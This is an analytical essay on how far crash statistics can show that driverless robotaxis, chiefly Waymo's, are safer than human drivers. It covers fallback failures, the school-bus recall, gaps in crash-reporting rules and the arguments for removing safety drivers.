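At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him. By these accounts, neither Waymo caused a death, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include both deaths.

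Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. But its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so there were at most three fatal crashes by June 2026, not including any cases still waiting for a police report.

Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the same cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is about twice the rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each driver. If six fatal crashes are expected, there is about a 6% chance of seeing two or fewer and a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer.

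The record therefore suggests fewer deaths but does not prove it. With two fatal crashes, Waymo would need about 286 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. With three, it would need 352 million. Its total has probably passed 286 million miles since June, but Waymo cannot look at the results and then pick the cutoff date that most favors it.

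Waymo also cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software handles familiar causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and inattention, but the simulation can't show whether the software would cause kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers never have.

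### Tesla, Zoox, Baidu and Cruise

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies publish little or nothing about their driverless mileage and no national rule requires them to. Without the mileage, a count of crashes doesn't show whether a company's record is good or bad.

Zoox reported 53 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, ten of them possibly serious enough for a police report. The federal data lists none of them as driverless, so they are better evidence about Zoox's cars with a person on board than about the robotaxis it runs now. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the IIHS study period ended. Its safety figures for privately owned cars don't show how safe the robotaxis are, because an owner is supposed to watch the road and correct the software's mistakes. NHTSA's order doesn't cover Baidu's cars in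 China, and one evening in Wuhan with no reported injuries is not enough to calculate a crash rate.

Cruise's crash record is the best reason not to assume that other companies' driverless vehicles crash as rarely as Waymo's. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. IIHS later counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that might have warranted a police report. If Cruise drove about five million driverless miles, as its own figure suggests, that is roughly 8 per million miles, more than three times IIHS's rate for human drivers in San Francisco. The mileage is uncertain. Cruise drove mostly in San Francisco, where driving is difficult, but Waymo's rate there was below the human rate.

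Waymo and Cruise both ran Level 4 cars with lidar, radar, cameras and remote assistants, but a prediction of Cruise's results based on Waymo's would have been badly wrong. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and Zoox built a vehicle without a steering wheel, so their cars differ from Waymo's at least as much as Cruise's did.

Waymo's crash record provides little evidence about how its own cars perform on freeways, where they have driven too few miles for a comparison, and none about snow, which hardly falls in the five areas the record covers. It also does not cover newer markets such as Miami Beach. The Machine Record lists a July crash there in which a car hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo.

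## Does a low crash rate show that the fallback works?

Waymo's cars have had about 67 injury crashes per 100 million miles, far fewer than human drivers would have had in the same places. But that rate covers everything the cars do, and they spend very little time performing a fallback, so fallbacks could fail quite often and still hardly affect the rate.

### Three factors behind the injuries

The number of people a bad fallback hurts depends on how often the car needs it, how often it then fails, and how often a failure injures someone. Let *n* be the miles driven, *d* the demands per mile, *p* the probability of failure on demand, and *h* the share of failures that lead to an injury crash. The expected number of injury crashes from failed fallbacks is

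*n* × *d* × *p* × *h*

A fallback fails if the car stops in an unacceptable place, hurts someone on the way there, moves off again too soon, or never begins to stop.

No company publishes *d* or *p*, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and needs its fallback once every 10,000 miles, which makes 10,000 demands. Suppose also that 1% of failures injure someone, and that the fleet has 70 injury crashes from all other causes, which is close to Waymo's actual rate.

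| The fallback fails on | Failures | Injury crashes they cause | All injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 demand in 100 | 100 | 1 | 71 |
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 70.1 |

Improving the fallback from 1 failure in 100 to 1 in 1,000 prevents less than one injury crash. When 70 crashes are expected, chance alone could produce a total anywhere from about 54 to 86, so even a fallback that fails one time in ten could go unnoticed. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it would take more than 50 billion miles to tell the second row from the third by their crash totals. Even then, someone would have to know exactly how many crashes the fleet would have had with a perfect fallback.

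Very different cars can also have the same injury crash rate. A car that needs its fallback only once in 100,000 miles, but whose fallback fails 1 time in 10, causes one injury crash per 100 million miles, the same rate as the car in the second row.

Suppose the company moves its cars to freeways, where a stopped car is in more danger, and 10% of fallback failures there injure someone instead of 1%. The fallback that fails on 1 demand in 100 would then cause 10 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and the one that fails on 1 in 1,000 would cause one. The company couldn't have told from its crash total in the city which fallback it had.

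The factors also tend to get worse together, since the heavy spray that forces a car to pull over also makes pulling over harder. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 demands come in good weather, when 0.1% of fallbacks fail and 1% of those failures injure someone. The other 1,000 come in storms, when both rates are 5%. The storms then account for a tenth of the demands but 2.5 injury crashes, compared with 0.09 in good weather.

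### How many successful stops would be enough?

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a count of incidents cannot measure risk without knowing how widely the system is used and what share of incidents gets reported. They use driverless cars as a favourable example because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. Miles work as a measure of exposure for collisions, but a car tests its fallback only when it needs one, so exposure for a fallback should be measured by the number of times the car needs it.

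If a company recorded every demand and its outcome, the 3/*n* rule for a record without deaths would also apply to demands, with *n* counting independent demands instead of miles.

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Miles needed, at one demand per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 million |

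To show that the fallback fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed, it must work about 3,000 times without a failure, or be needed about 4,700 times with only one failure. Waymo's cars drove 30 million miles in under two months this spring. If they needed the fallback once every 10,000 miles, two months of complete records could be enough to show this, while crash totals from 50 billion miles could not.

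To show that the fallback works, the records would have to be complete, and a log that only records fallbacks the car begins leaves out the ones it should have begun but didn't. Suppose a car needs to fall back 3,050 times. It does so correctly 3,000 times and misses the other 50 because its software detects nothing wrong. The log shows 3,000 successes and no failures, but the fallback has failed 1 time in 61. A car can also detect the danger and still not stop. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because on faster roads a car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane it had detected, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

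The mix of demands on the fallback matters too. Suppose 2,970 of the 3,000 successes were planned stops at the edge of the service area and 30 were responses to power failures. The record would then be strong evidence about planned stops, but for power failures it would rule out only a fallback failure rate above about 1 in 10.

Finally, the successes have to be independent. Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the San Francisco blackout. Even if every stop had been acceptable, it would be wrong to put 1,593 into the formula and conclude that the fallback fails less than once in 530 demands. The stops had the same cause and happened on the same evening, and the cars ran similar software and waited for the same overloaded assistants. A response that was acceptable or bad at one dark junction was therefore probably the same at most of the others.

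Survey statisticians have a correction for results that come in clusters like this. It divides the number of results by

1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*

where *ρ* measures how alike the results in a cluster are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same.

| *ρ* | 1,593 stops are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,593 independent tests |
| 0.01 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Nobody has published an estimate of *ρ* for the blackout, but even a slight similarity between the stops would make them equivalent to far fewer than 1,593 independent tests. Because the stops had so much in common, the evening was closer to one test than to 1,593. The junctions and traffic differed, so a detailed log of the stops could show a good deal about how those cars behaved at dark signals, but very little about how they would cope with an earthquake or a failed lidar.

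### The school buses

In Texas and other American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025 Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but set off again while its stop arm was still out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses, and after the update the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus. The feature for not holding up buses was older than the release but had not caused this behaviour before, so a long record of correct stops under the earlier software would not have ruled out this failure.

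Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The company finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 of them on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn. At that pace, they covered roughly 18 million miles between the release and the completed fix. At Waymo's long-run rate, about 12 injury crashes would be expected over that distance. The defect caused no injury crashes, so an analyst with only the crash totals would have had no reason to suspect it.

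NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October after a media report of a single incident, and judged from the fleet's mileage that there had probably been others (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). By 24 November the Austin school district had documented 19, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official to Waymo (Topka, 2025). The district had the evidence because its buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, Education Week (2026) reported. Those cameras would not record a driverless car that stops in a bad place on a freeway. By contrast, when a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a crash report was enough to start an investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

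The violations continued after the fix. One of them, on 12 January 2026, was the case in which a remote assistant gave a Waymo car wrong information. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without crashing.

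Most of the autumn incidents were failures of ordinary driving, since stopping for a school bus is part of a normal trip. The January incident looks more like a failed fallback. The software could not determine what was in front of the car, so the car stopped safely and asked for help, but it then drove on when it should have stayed stopped. Both kinds of incident put children at risk without adding a crash to the record.

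Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall. Waymo's cars quite possibly do it less often, but crash data could not settle that comparison either.

The absence of collisions also does not show that the school bus passes were safe. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) lists 19 documented violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Even if none of these 25 passes injured anyone, the chance of hitting someone on each pass could plausibly be as high as 11%. The real figure is probably far lower, but 25 passes are too few to show that.

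On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency wrote that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. The total is probably well above the published counts. One week after the fix, Austin had documented 19 incidents, and by January it had documented only 23, so unless many of the 19 happened during that week, NHTSA must know of many others.

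Waymo says it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and pursues it. Only weeks after the query began, Waymo recalled its whole fleet for a similar fault. Its cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

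### What companies have to report

American companies report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which defines a crash as a physical impact that causes damage, injury or death. Unlike Waymo's own crash count, the order also covers a collision between other vehicles if the driverless car contributed to it or someone alleges that it did.

Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. The same deadline applies when any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. If a car stops in the middle lane of a freeway and nothing hits it, the stop does not appear in either type of report.

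The order's $1,000 damage threshold applies when another vehicle runs into the company's car, so it also leaves out many of the minor crashes that a badly chosen stop would cause. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA explains that it meant to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. Most of these are presumably trivial bumps at traffic lights, but a car that has just performed a fallback is also stationary, and a light bump from behind may be the only sign that it stopped in the wrong place. NHTSA accepts that a stationary car can contribute to a crash, and it still receives reports of the severe ones.

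The order has another gap if read literally. It covers a crash only if the automated driving system was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. If a car's computers failed and it stood in its lane for two minutes before a truck hit it, the company might not have to report the crash.

When a company files a crash report, it can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and parts of the written account. A reader would look in the last two for signs that the car had been performing a fallback.

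In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to collect mileage because it uses the order as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies. The order is reasonable for that purpose, and NHTSA can demand more information once it opens an investigation. It can also investigate without a crash, as it did with the school buses. But somebody outside the company has to notice the problem first, and a failed fallback on an empty road at night may have no witnesses. The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, and could reconsider these choices when it does.

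California also counts stops, but only those that last at least two minutes and need outside help to end. The count leaves out a car that stands in a fast lane for 90 seconds but includes one that waits ten minutes in a lay-by for a technician. It shows how often cars get stuck, which is useful to a city, but not how often they stop somewhere dangerous. Getting the figure can also take time. Waymo at first declined to give it for the blackout.

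The new UN regulation comes closest to covering the fallback itself, because its list of reportable occurrences includes a system's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. In April 2026, SAE criticised this item for not covering stops in unsafe places and, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its proposal, for leaving out conflicts that occur on the way to the stop. The Cruise robotaxi eventually stopped, so a rule based only on whether it had stopped could have counted its fallback as a success. SAE commented two months before the UN's vehicle forum approved the regulation, so the final text may differ.

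Taken together, the three rules leave some failures unreported:

| What happens | US order | California's stoppage count | UN item on failed stops (April 2026 wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car needs to stop but drives on, and hits nothing | No | No | Yes |
| It blocks a live lane for ten minutes until someone helps | No | Yes | No, if the stop counts as a mitigated risk condition |
| It stands in a fast lane for 90 seconds and then drives on | No | No | No, if the stop counts as a mitigated risk condition |
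| Another car bumps it there, causing $800 of damage and no injuries | No | No | No, if the stop counts as a mitigated risk condition |

Even a complete list of failures would not give the failure rate. Ten failed stops in a year would be a good result for a fleet that needed its fallback 100,000 times and a terrible one for a fleet that needed it 50 times. A regulator would also have to know how many times the fallback was needed, and none of these three measures includes that number.

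### What a low crash total does establish

Crashes are still the harm that matters most. A fallback that often leaves cars in awkward places but never hurts anyone is a nuisance, and a company with limited engineers might be right to work first on the causes of its 70 other injury crashes. A low crash total also limits how much harm failed fallbacks can have done so far. Even if they had caused all 183 injury crashes in Waymo's record, human drivers would have had more than five times as many over the same distance. Failed fallbacks can have caused at most three crashes with serious injuries. These limits don't cover delayed ambulances or crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, but they are strong evidence that bad fallbacks have not been injuring people on a large scale.

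Someone defending the crash record could tighten the limit by reading the account of every crash. Suppose such a reader went through all 271 million miles and found no injury crash that a failed fallback had caused. By the 3/*n* rule, failed fallbacks would then cause fewer than about 1.1 injury crashes per 100 million miles. That would be a valuable result, and much more precise than anything the overall total can offer. But turning it into a failure rate would still require the two factors that nobody publishes:

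| The car needs its fallback | Failures that injure someone | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 10,000 miles | 1% | 1.1% |
| Once per 10,000 miles | 0.1% | 11% |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 1% | 11% |
| Once per 100,000 miles | 0.1% | No limit |

In the last case, the fallback could fail every single time and still be consistent with the clean record.

A company could fairly argue that the fallback's failure rate hardly matters while its cars stay on the same streets with the same software, because injuries stay low whatever the rate is. But this is a poor argument for expanding to faster roads, where each failure is likely to do more harm.

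Waymo's crash record on surface streets could show little about how safely its cars would handle freeways. In July 2026 the company recalled its software because cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Between 1 October and 9 November its cars had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury, Rivers reported. California's motor vehicle department still called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide. At the time, Waymo was reporting 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison covers only surface streets.

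## What is the argument for driving without a safety driver?

A company can learn little about its fallback from crash totals, so the cautious course might seem to be keeping a trained person behind the wheel in case it fails. Robotaxi companies take that person out anyway. Money is one reason, since a robotaxi with a paid driver is only an expensive taxi. But there is also a safety argument, which has four premises:

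1. People are bad at watching automation that rarely fails, so a safety driver protects others less than one would expect.
2. A driver who takes over hides what the car would have done by itself.
3. A car designed to stop by itself does not need a person to stop it.
4. If the car is already safer than human drivers, delay costs lives.

### Do people watch reliable automation badly?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with one operator in the driver's seat. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She last looked down about 6 seconds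 before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

The investigators attributed the distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that nearly always works. They cited research on air traffic control, industrial monitoring and aviation crashes, including a finding that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. A safety driver's watchfulness therefore tends to decline as the car improves.

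The failures can be rare, judging by Waymo's figures. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) describe 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators. They estimate that the operators' takeovers prevented 27 contacts with other road users, or one per 226,000 miles. At an assumed average of 25 mph, an operator working full time would prevent one contact every four and a half years.

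The Tempe crash is weaker evidence about safety drivers whose employer supervises them properly. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Waymo's operators had strict phone rules and were continually monitored for drowsiness, and they prevented contacts. People are poor monitors, but good management can improve their performance, and even poor monitoring may be better than none.

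The Tempe crash also exposed a problem in how Uber had designed the car. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. It then classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing. When it registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and it expected the operator to take over in a real emergency. Even after the delay, the software would brake at full force only if that would prevent the crash, not if it would merely make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

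So Uber had accepted a weaker automatic response because a person was there to make up for it. This is a good reason to design a car as if nobody were on board. But removing the operator from Uber's car without changing the design would have made it more dangerous.

### What does a takeover hide?

When a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian, nobody learns whether the car would have braked on its own. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Their operators had trained for people crossing away from a crosswalk and occasionally met them, but the software was not designed to expect such pedestrians. Little in the earlier record would have revealed this gap. Another vehicle hit the Uber in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had in automated mode over the previous year and a half.

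Engineers can partly reconstruct what would have happened without a takeover with counterfactual simulation. Waymo starts from the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover. It then runs the software version the car was using, calculates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds, and checks whether that path overlaps with anyone else's recorded path.

Paths can overlap in a simple replay even when the people involved would have avoided a crash. Suppose the software would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator could tell the pedestrian was not going to cross, took over and kept up the car's speed. The driver behind had no reason to brake, so a replay of his recorded path would run him into the slowing Waymo. In reality, he would probably have slowed too. Where paths overlap, Waymo therefore replaces the other person's recorded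 path with the output of a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no contact in the simulation. Adding the rest to the contacts that really happened gives this record, which includes 65,000 miles driven without an operator up to September 2020:

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 | 30 |
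| Possible injury, no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All | 18 | 29 | 47 |

Two of the 29 simulated contacts also happened in reality, but would have been worse without the takeover. The cars therefore touched something 19 times with an operator on board, and would have done so 46 times if nobody had taken over. The actual crash record alone would have made the software look about two and a half times better at avoiding contacts than it was.

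Nearly all the contacts involved a mistake by another road user. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night, and the operator took over before the cars could collide. In a simulation without the takeover, the software braked to a complete stop in the lane and the other car hit the Waymo at 29 mph.

### How far can anyone trust the simulation?

Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The other driver might have reacted sooner than the model assumes and avoided a simulated crash, or might have been looking at a phone and crashed where the simulation showed a near miss.

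The method is likely to find too few crashes in one respect. Waymo uses its model of human behaviour only where the paths overlap, so the model can remove a crash from the replay but cannot add one. For example, when an operator brakes early and the driver behind slows in response, the replay keeps that driver's early slowing even if the software would have braked later and given less warning.

The model also produces only one response to each situation. If 1,000 takeovers each prevented a 1% chance of a crash (an invented figure), they would have prevented about ten crashes in total, but a model that always gives the other driver the typical reaction could predict none. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to a range of reactions instead, though this would be more complicated.

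Waymo's later record provides a rough check on the simulation. The table implies that the cars would have had about 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles if nobody had taken over, while Waymo's driverless cars have since had about 0.3. The simulation therefore does not seem to have overstated the safety of driverless operation. But the software, the vehicles and the cities have changed since 2019, and better software could hide a large error in the simulation. A better test would be to run the simulation from moments when nobody took over and compare the results with what happened. Schwall and colleagues do not report such a test.

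Companies can also choose which simulations to publish. Waymo's *beyond the bike lane* (2021) describes a cyclist who fell in front of one of the company's cars in Arizona. A human specialist took over, and a simulation showed that the software would have responded safely too. One favourable case is weak evidence. The 2020 paper is much better evidence because it lists every contact, including 29 simulated ones that outsiders would not otherwise have known about.

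The simulation leaves out most of what matters about the fallback. It covers only a few seconds, though pulling over can take much longer, and like a crash record it misses bad stops that cause no contact. If an operator took over because the car was about to stop across a junction, that would count among the 99.9% of takeovers that led to no contact. To find such failures, a company would have to continue the simulation until the car stopped and then judge the stopping place. Replaying the software would also not show how a power failure would affect the car's hardware.

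### Does a car that can stop itself still need a person?

A car that can reliably bring itself to a safe stop doesn't need a safety driver for that task. But a car designed to stop safely may not do so, because something still has to trigger the stop. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip that killed the woman in Tempe, so a fallback that waited for a fault would not have started.

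This premise also conflicts with the one about hidden failures. If takeovers hide how well the fallback performs, a company cannot use years of driving with safety drivers as evidence that the fallback works. It can get some evidence by having engineers cause faults on purpose and telling the driver to step in only if someone is about to get hurt.

A safety driver may be a poor guard against a sudden misjudgement at speed but still be very useful once the car has stopped. The research on complacency is about failures that people don't notice, whereas a fallback often begins with something that nobody on board could miss, such as a collision or an unexpected stop. Even a daydreaming driver would have felt the Cruise robotaxi run over the pedestrian, which supports Koopman's view that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging. At the dark junctions during the San Francisco blackout,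 a driver could have looked both ways and driven on.

### What does waiting cost?

The best-known argument against delay comes from RAND. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared a policy that allows automated cars on the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios:

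| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of American miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-introduction scenario, the cars become about 90% safer than today's drivers by 2035. The benefit of starting early comes from the extra years on the road and from the assumption that cars improve faster when they drive more. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that early introduction did better in nearly all the conditions the researchers tried over the short term, and in all of them over the long term. Waiting did about as well only if cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought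 implausible.

The model's results depend on the user's assumptions about how safe the cars are at first, how quickly they improve and how fast they spread, so the results are not forecasts. RAND, which produced the model, disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the report.

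More importantly, the model is about when the public can use automated cars, not about when test cars should lose their safety drivers. A car with a safety driver can still gather experience, and if it is safer than a human-driven car, it still makes the trip safer. Keeping the driver leads to more deaths only if the expense keeps the fleet small. That would be a serious limit for a national fleet, but so far it is a small one for a single company. In the spring of 2026, Waymo was driving at a rate of about 200 million miles a year. Average human drivers would cause about two deaths over that distance, so replacing them with cars that were 80% safer would save fewer than two lives a year.

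The premise also applies only if the cars are safer than human drivers. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet whose death rate was truly 10% lower than that of human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that it was lower. A regulator who followed the 10% policy would therefore have to allow the cars before crash statistics could show whether they were slightly better or slightly worse than people. Kalra acknowledged this problem, asking how anyone would know when the cars had reached a given level of safety.

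She also thought the right time was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry. Uber did not resume testing until December 2018, nine months after Tempe, and Cruise lost its driverless permit within weeks of the dragging. A company that removes its drivers too early can therefore cause the delay it wanted to avoid.

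### When does a driver make the car safer?

Over a given distance, let *f* be the number of crashes that the car would have if left alone and *w* the share of them that the driver prevents. Let *g* be the number of needless takeovers and *x* the chance that one of them causes a crash. If the crashes are about equally severe, the driver lowers the immediate risk when

*f* × *w* > *g* × *x*

Takeovers by safety drivers sometimes cause crashes. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving at 21 mph in the middle lane of a road in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took over and steered right, into the path of a motorcyclist who was overtaking at 28 mph, according to GovTech's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*. The motorcyclist went to hospital. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports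 that the company's software was tracking both vehicles and, in a simulation, slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. One of Uber's operators had similarly steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

The 2019 data from Phoenix allow a rough comparison of the contacts that safety drivers prevented and caused. Takeovers prevented 27 contacts. These were fewer than 0.1% of all takeovers, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers in total. If there were 27,000, the drivers did more harm than good only if more than about 1 in 1,000 needless takeovers caused a contact. That seems unlikely, since the cars had only 19 real contacts while an operator was on board, and in most of these another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But Schwall and colleagues do not make clear whether they count a crash that follows a needless takeover, as in Mountain View.

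On these figures, Waymo's safety drivers made its cars safer in 2019. As the software improves, *f* falls, and if the drivers become complacent, *w* falls too. The drivers could eventually cause more crashes than they prevent. Checking whether that has happened would require the same takeover figures for the current software.

Even if removing the driver is worth the risk overall, the people exposed to that risk may not have chosen it. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out of sharing the road with driverless cars. Nobody asks them whether they accept human drivers either, so the lack of individual consent doesn't settle whether driverless cars should be allowed. A democratic society can accept a risk on everyone's behalf through its laws, but somebody has to examine the risk. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving automated-vehicle tests when Uber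 was testing in Tempe.

In a model by Morton and colleagues, a manufacturer receives a reward for establishing that its system is safe and a penalty for every hazardous event during testing. If it values the proof as much as avoiding nine hazardous events, it should never plan a round of testing that it expects to cause more than nine. This limit depends on how the manufacturer weighs proof of safety against hazardous events, and the people who might get hurt have no say in that weighting unless a regulator sets it. This objection is much weaker once there is good evidence that a car is safer than the human driver it replaces, because pedestrians then benefit too.

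### Does an empty driver's seat prove anything?

A company's decision to remove its safety drivers is only weak evidence that its cars are safe, because companies also remove drivers to save money, keep up with competitors or impress investors. Suppose 90% of companies with a safe car would remove the driver, and so would 60% of companies with an unsafe one (both figures are invented). The removal would then raise the odds that a given car is safe by a factor of only 1.5. Cruise removed its drivers, and its driverless cars appear to have crashed more often than human drivers in the same city.

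A short record without incidents adds little to the argument. In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" means that someone was injured, an average human driver would have about a 58% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, based on the human injury-crash rate that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for Austin.

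A good record with safety drivers does not show that the cars will do as well without them. Besides preventing crashes, a safety driver may inspect the car before a trip, talk to police officers and drive the car away after a bad stop. All of that improves the record, and without a safety driver, someone or something else has to do it. In Waymo's 2020 data, only about 1% of the miles were driverless. They included one crash, in which another driver hit the back of the Waymo hard enough to set off an airbag. That was too few miles to show whether driverless operation was safe or dangerous. Waymo had to rely mostly on miles with safety drivers, so it needed the simulation.

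Comparing crashes with and without a driver on board can also mislead. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with reported injuries happened with a test driver on board, but those cars were on high-speed tests, so the injuries do not show that test drivers made the cars more dangerous.

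### How do companies remove the driver?

Companies usually remove the driver in stages, and the person's position affects both how much help they can give and how much they hide:

| Where the person is | What they can do when the car makes a mistake | What they hide |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | Steer and brake at once | Much of what the car would have done |
| Front passenger seat | Stop the car, if they have a control for it | The outcome whenever they stop the car |
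| A chase car behind | Get to the car after it has stopped | Little of the car's first response |
| A remote centre | Answer the car's questions | How long the car would have been stuck without help |

A chase car deals fairly well with hidden failures. The driverless car has to complete its own fallback, and the people following arrive soon afterwards to move it or help an injured person. But they can do almost nothing about a crash that develops in two seconds.

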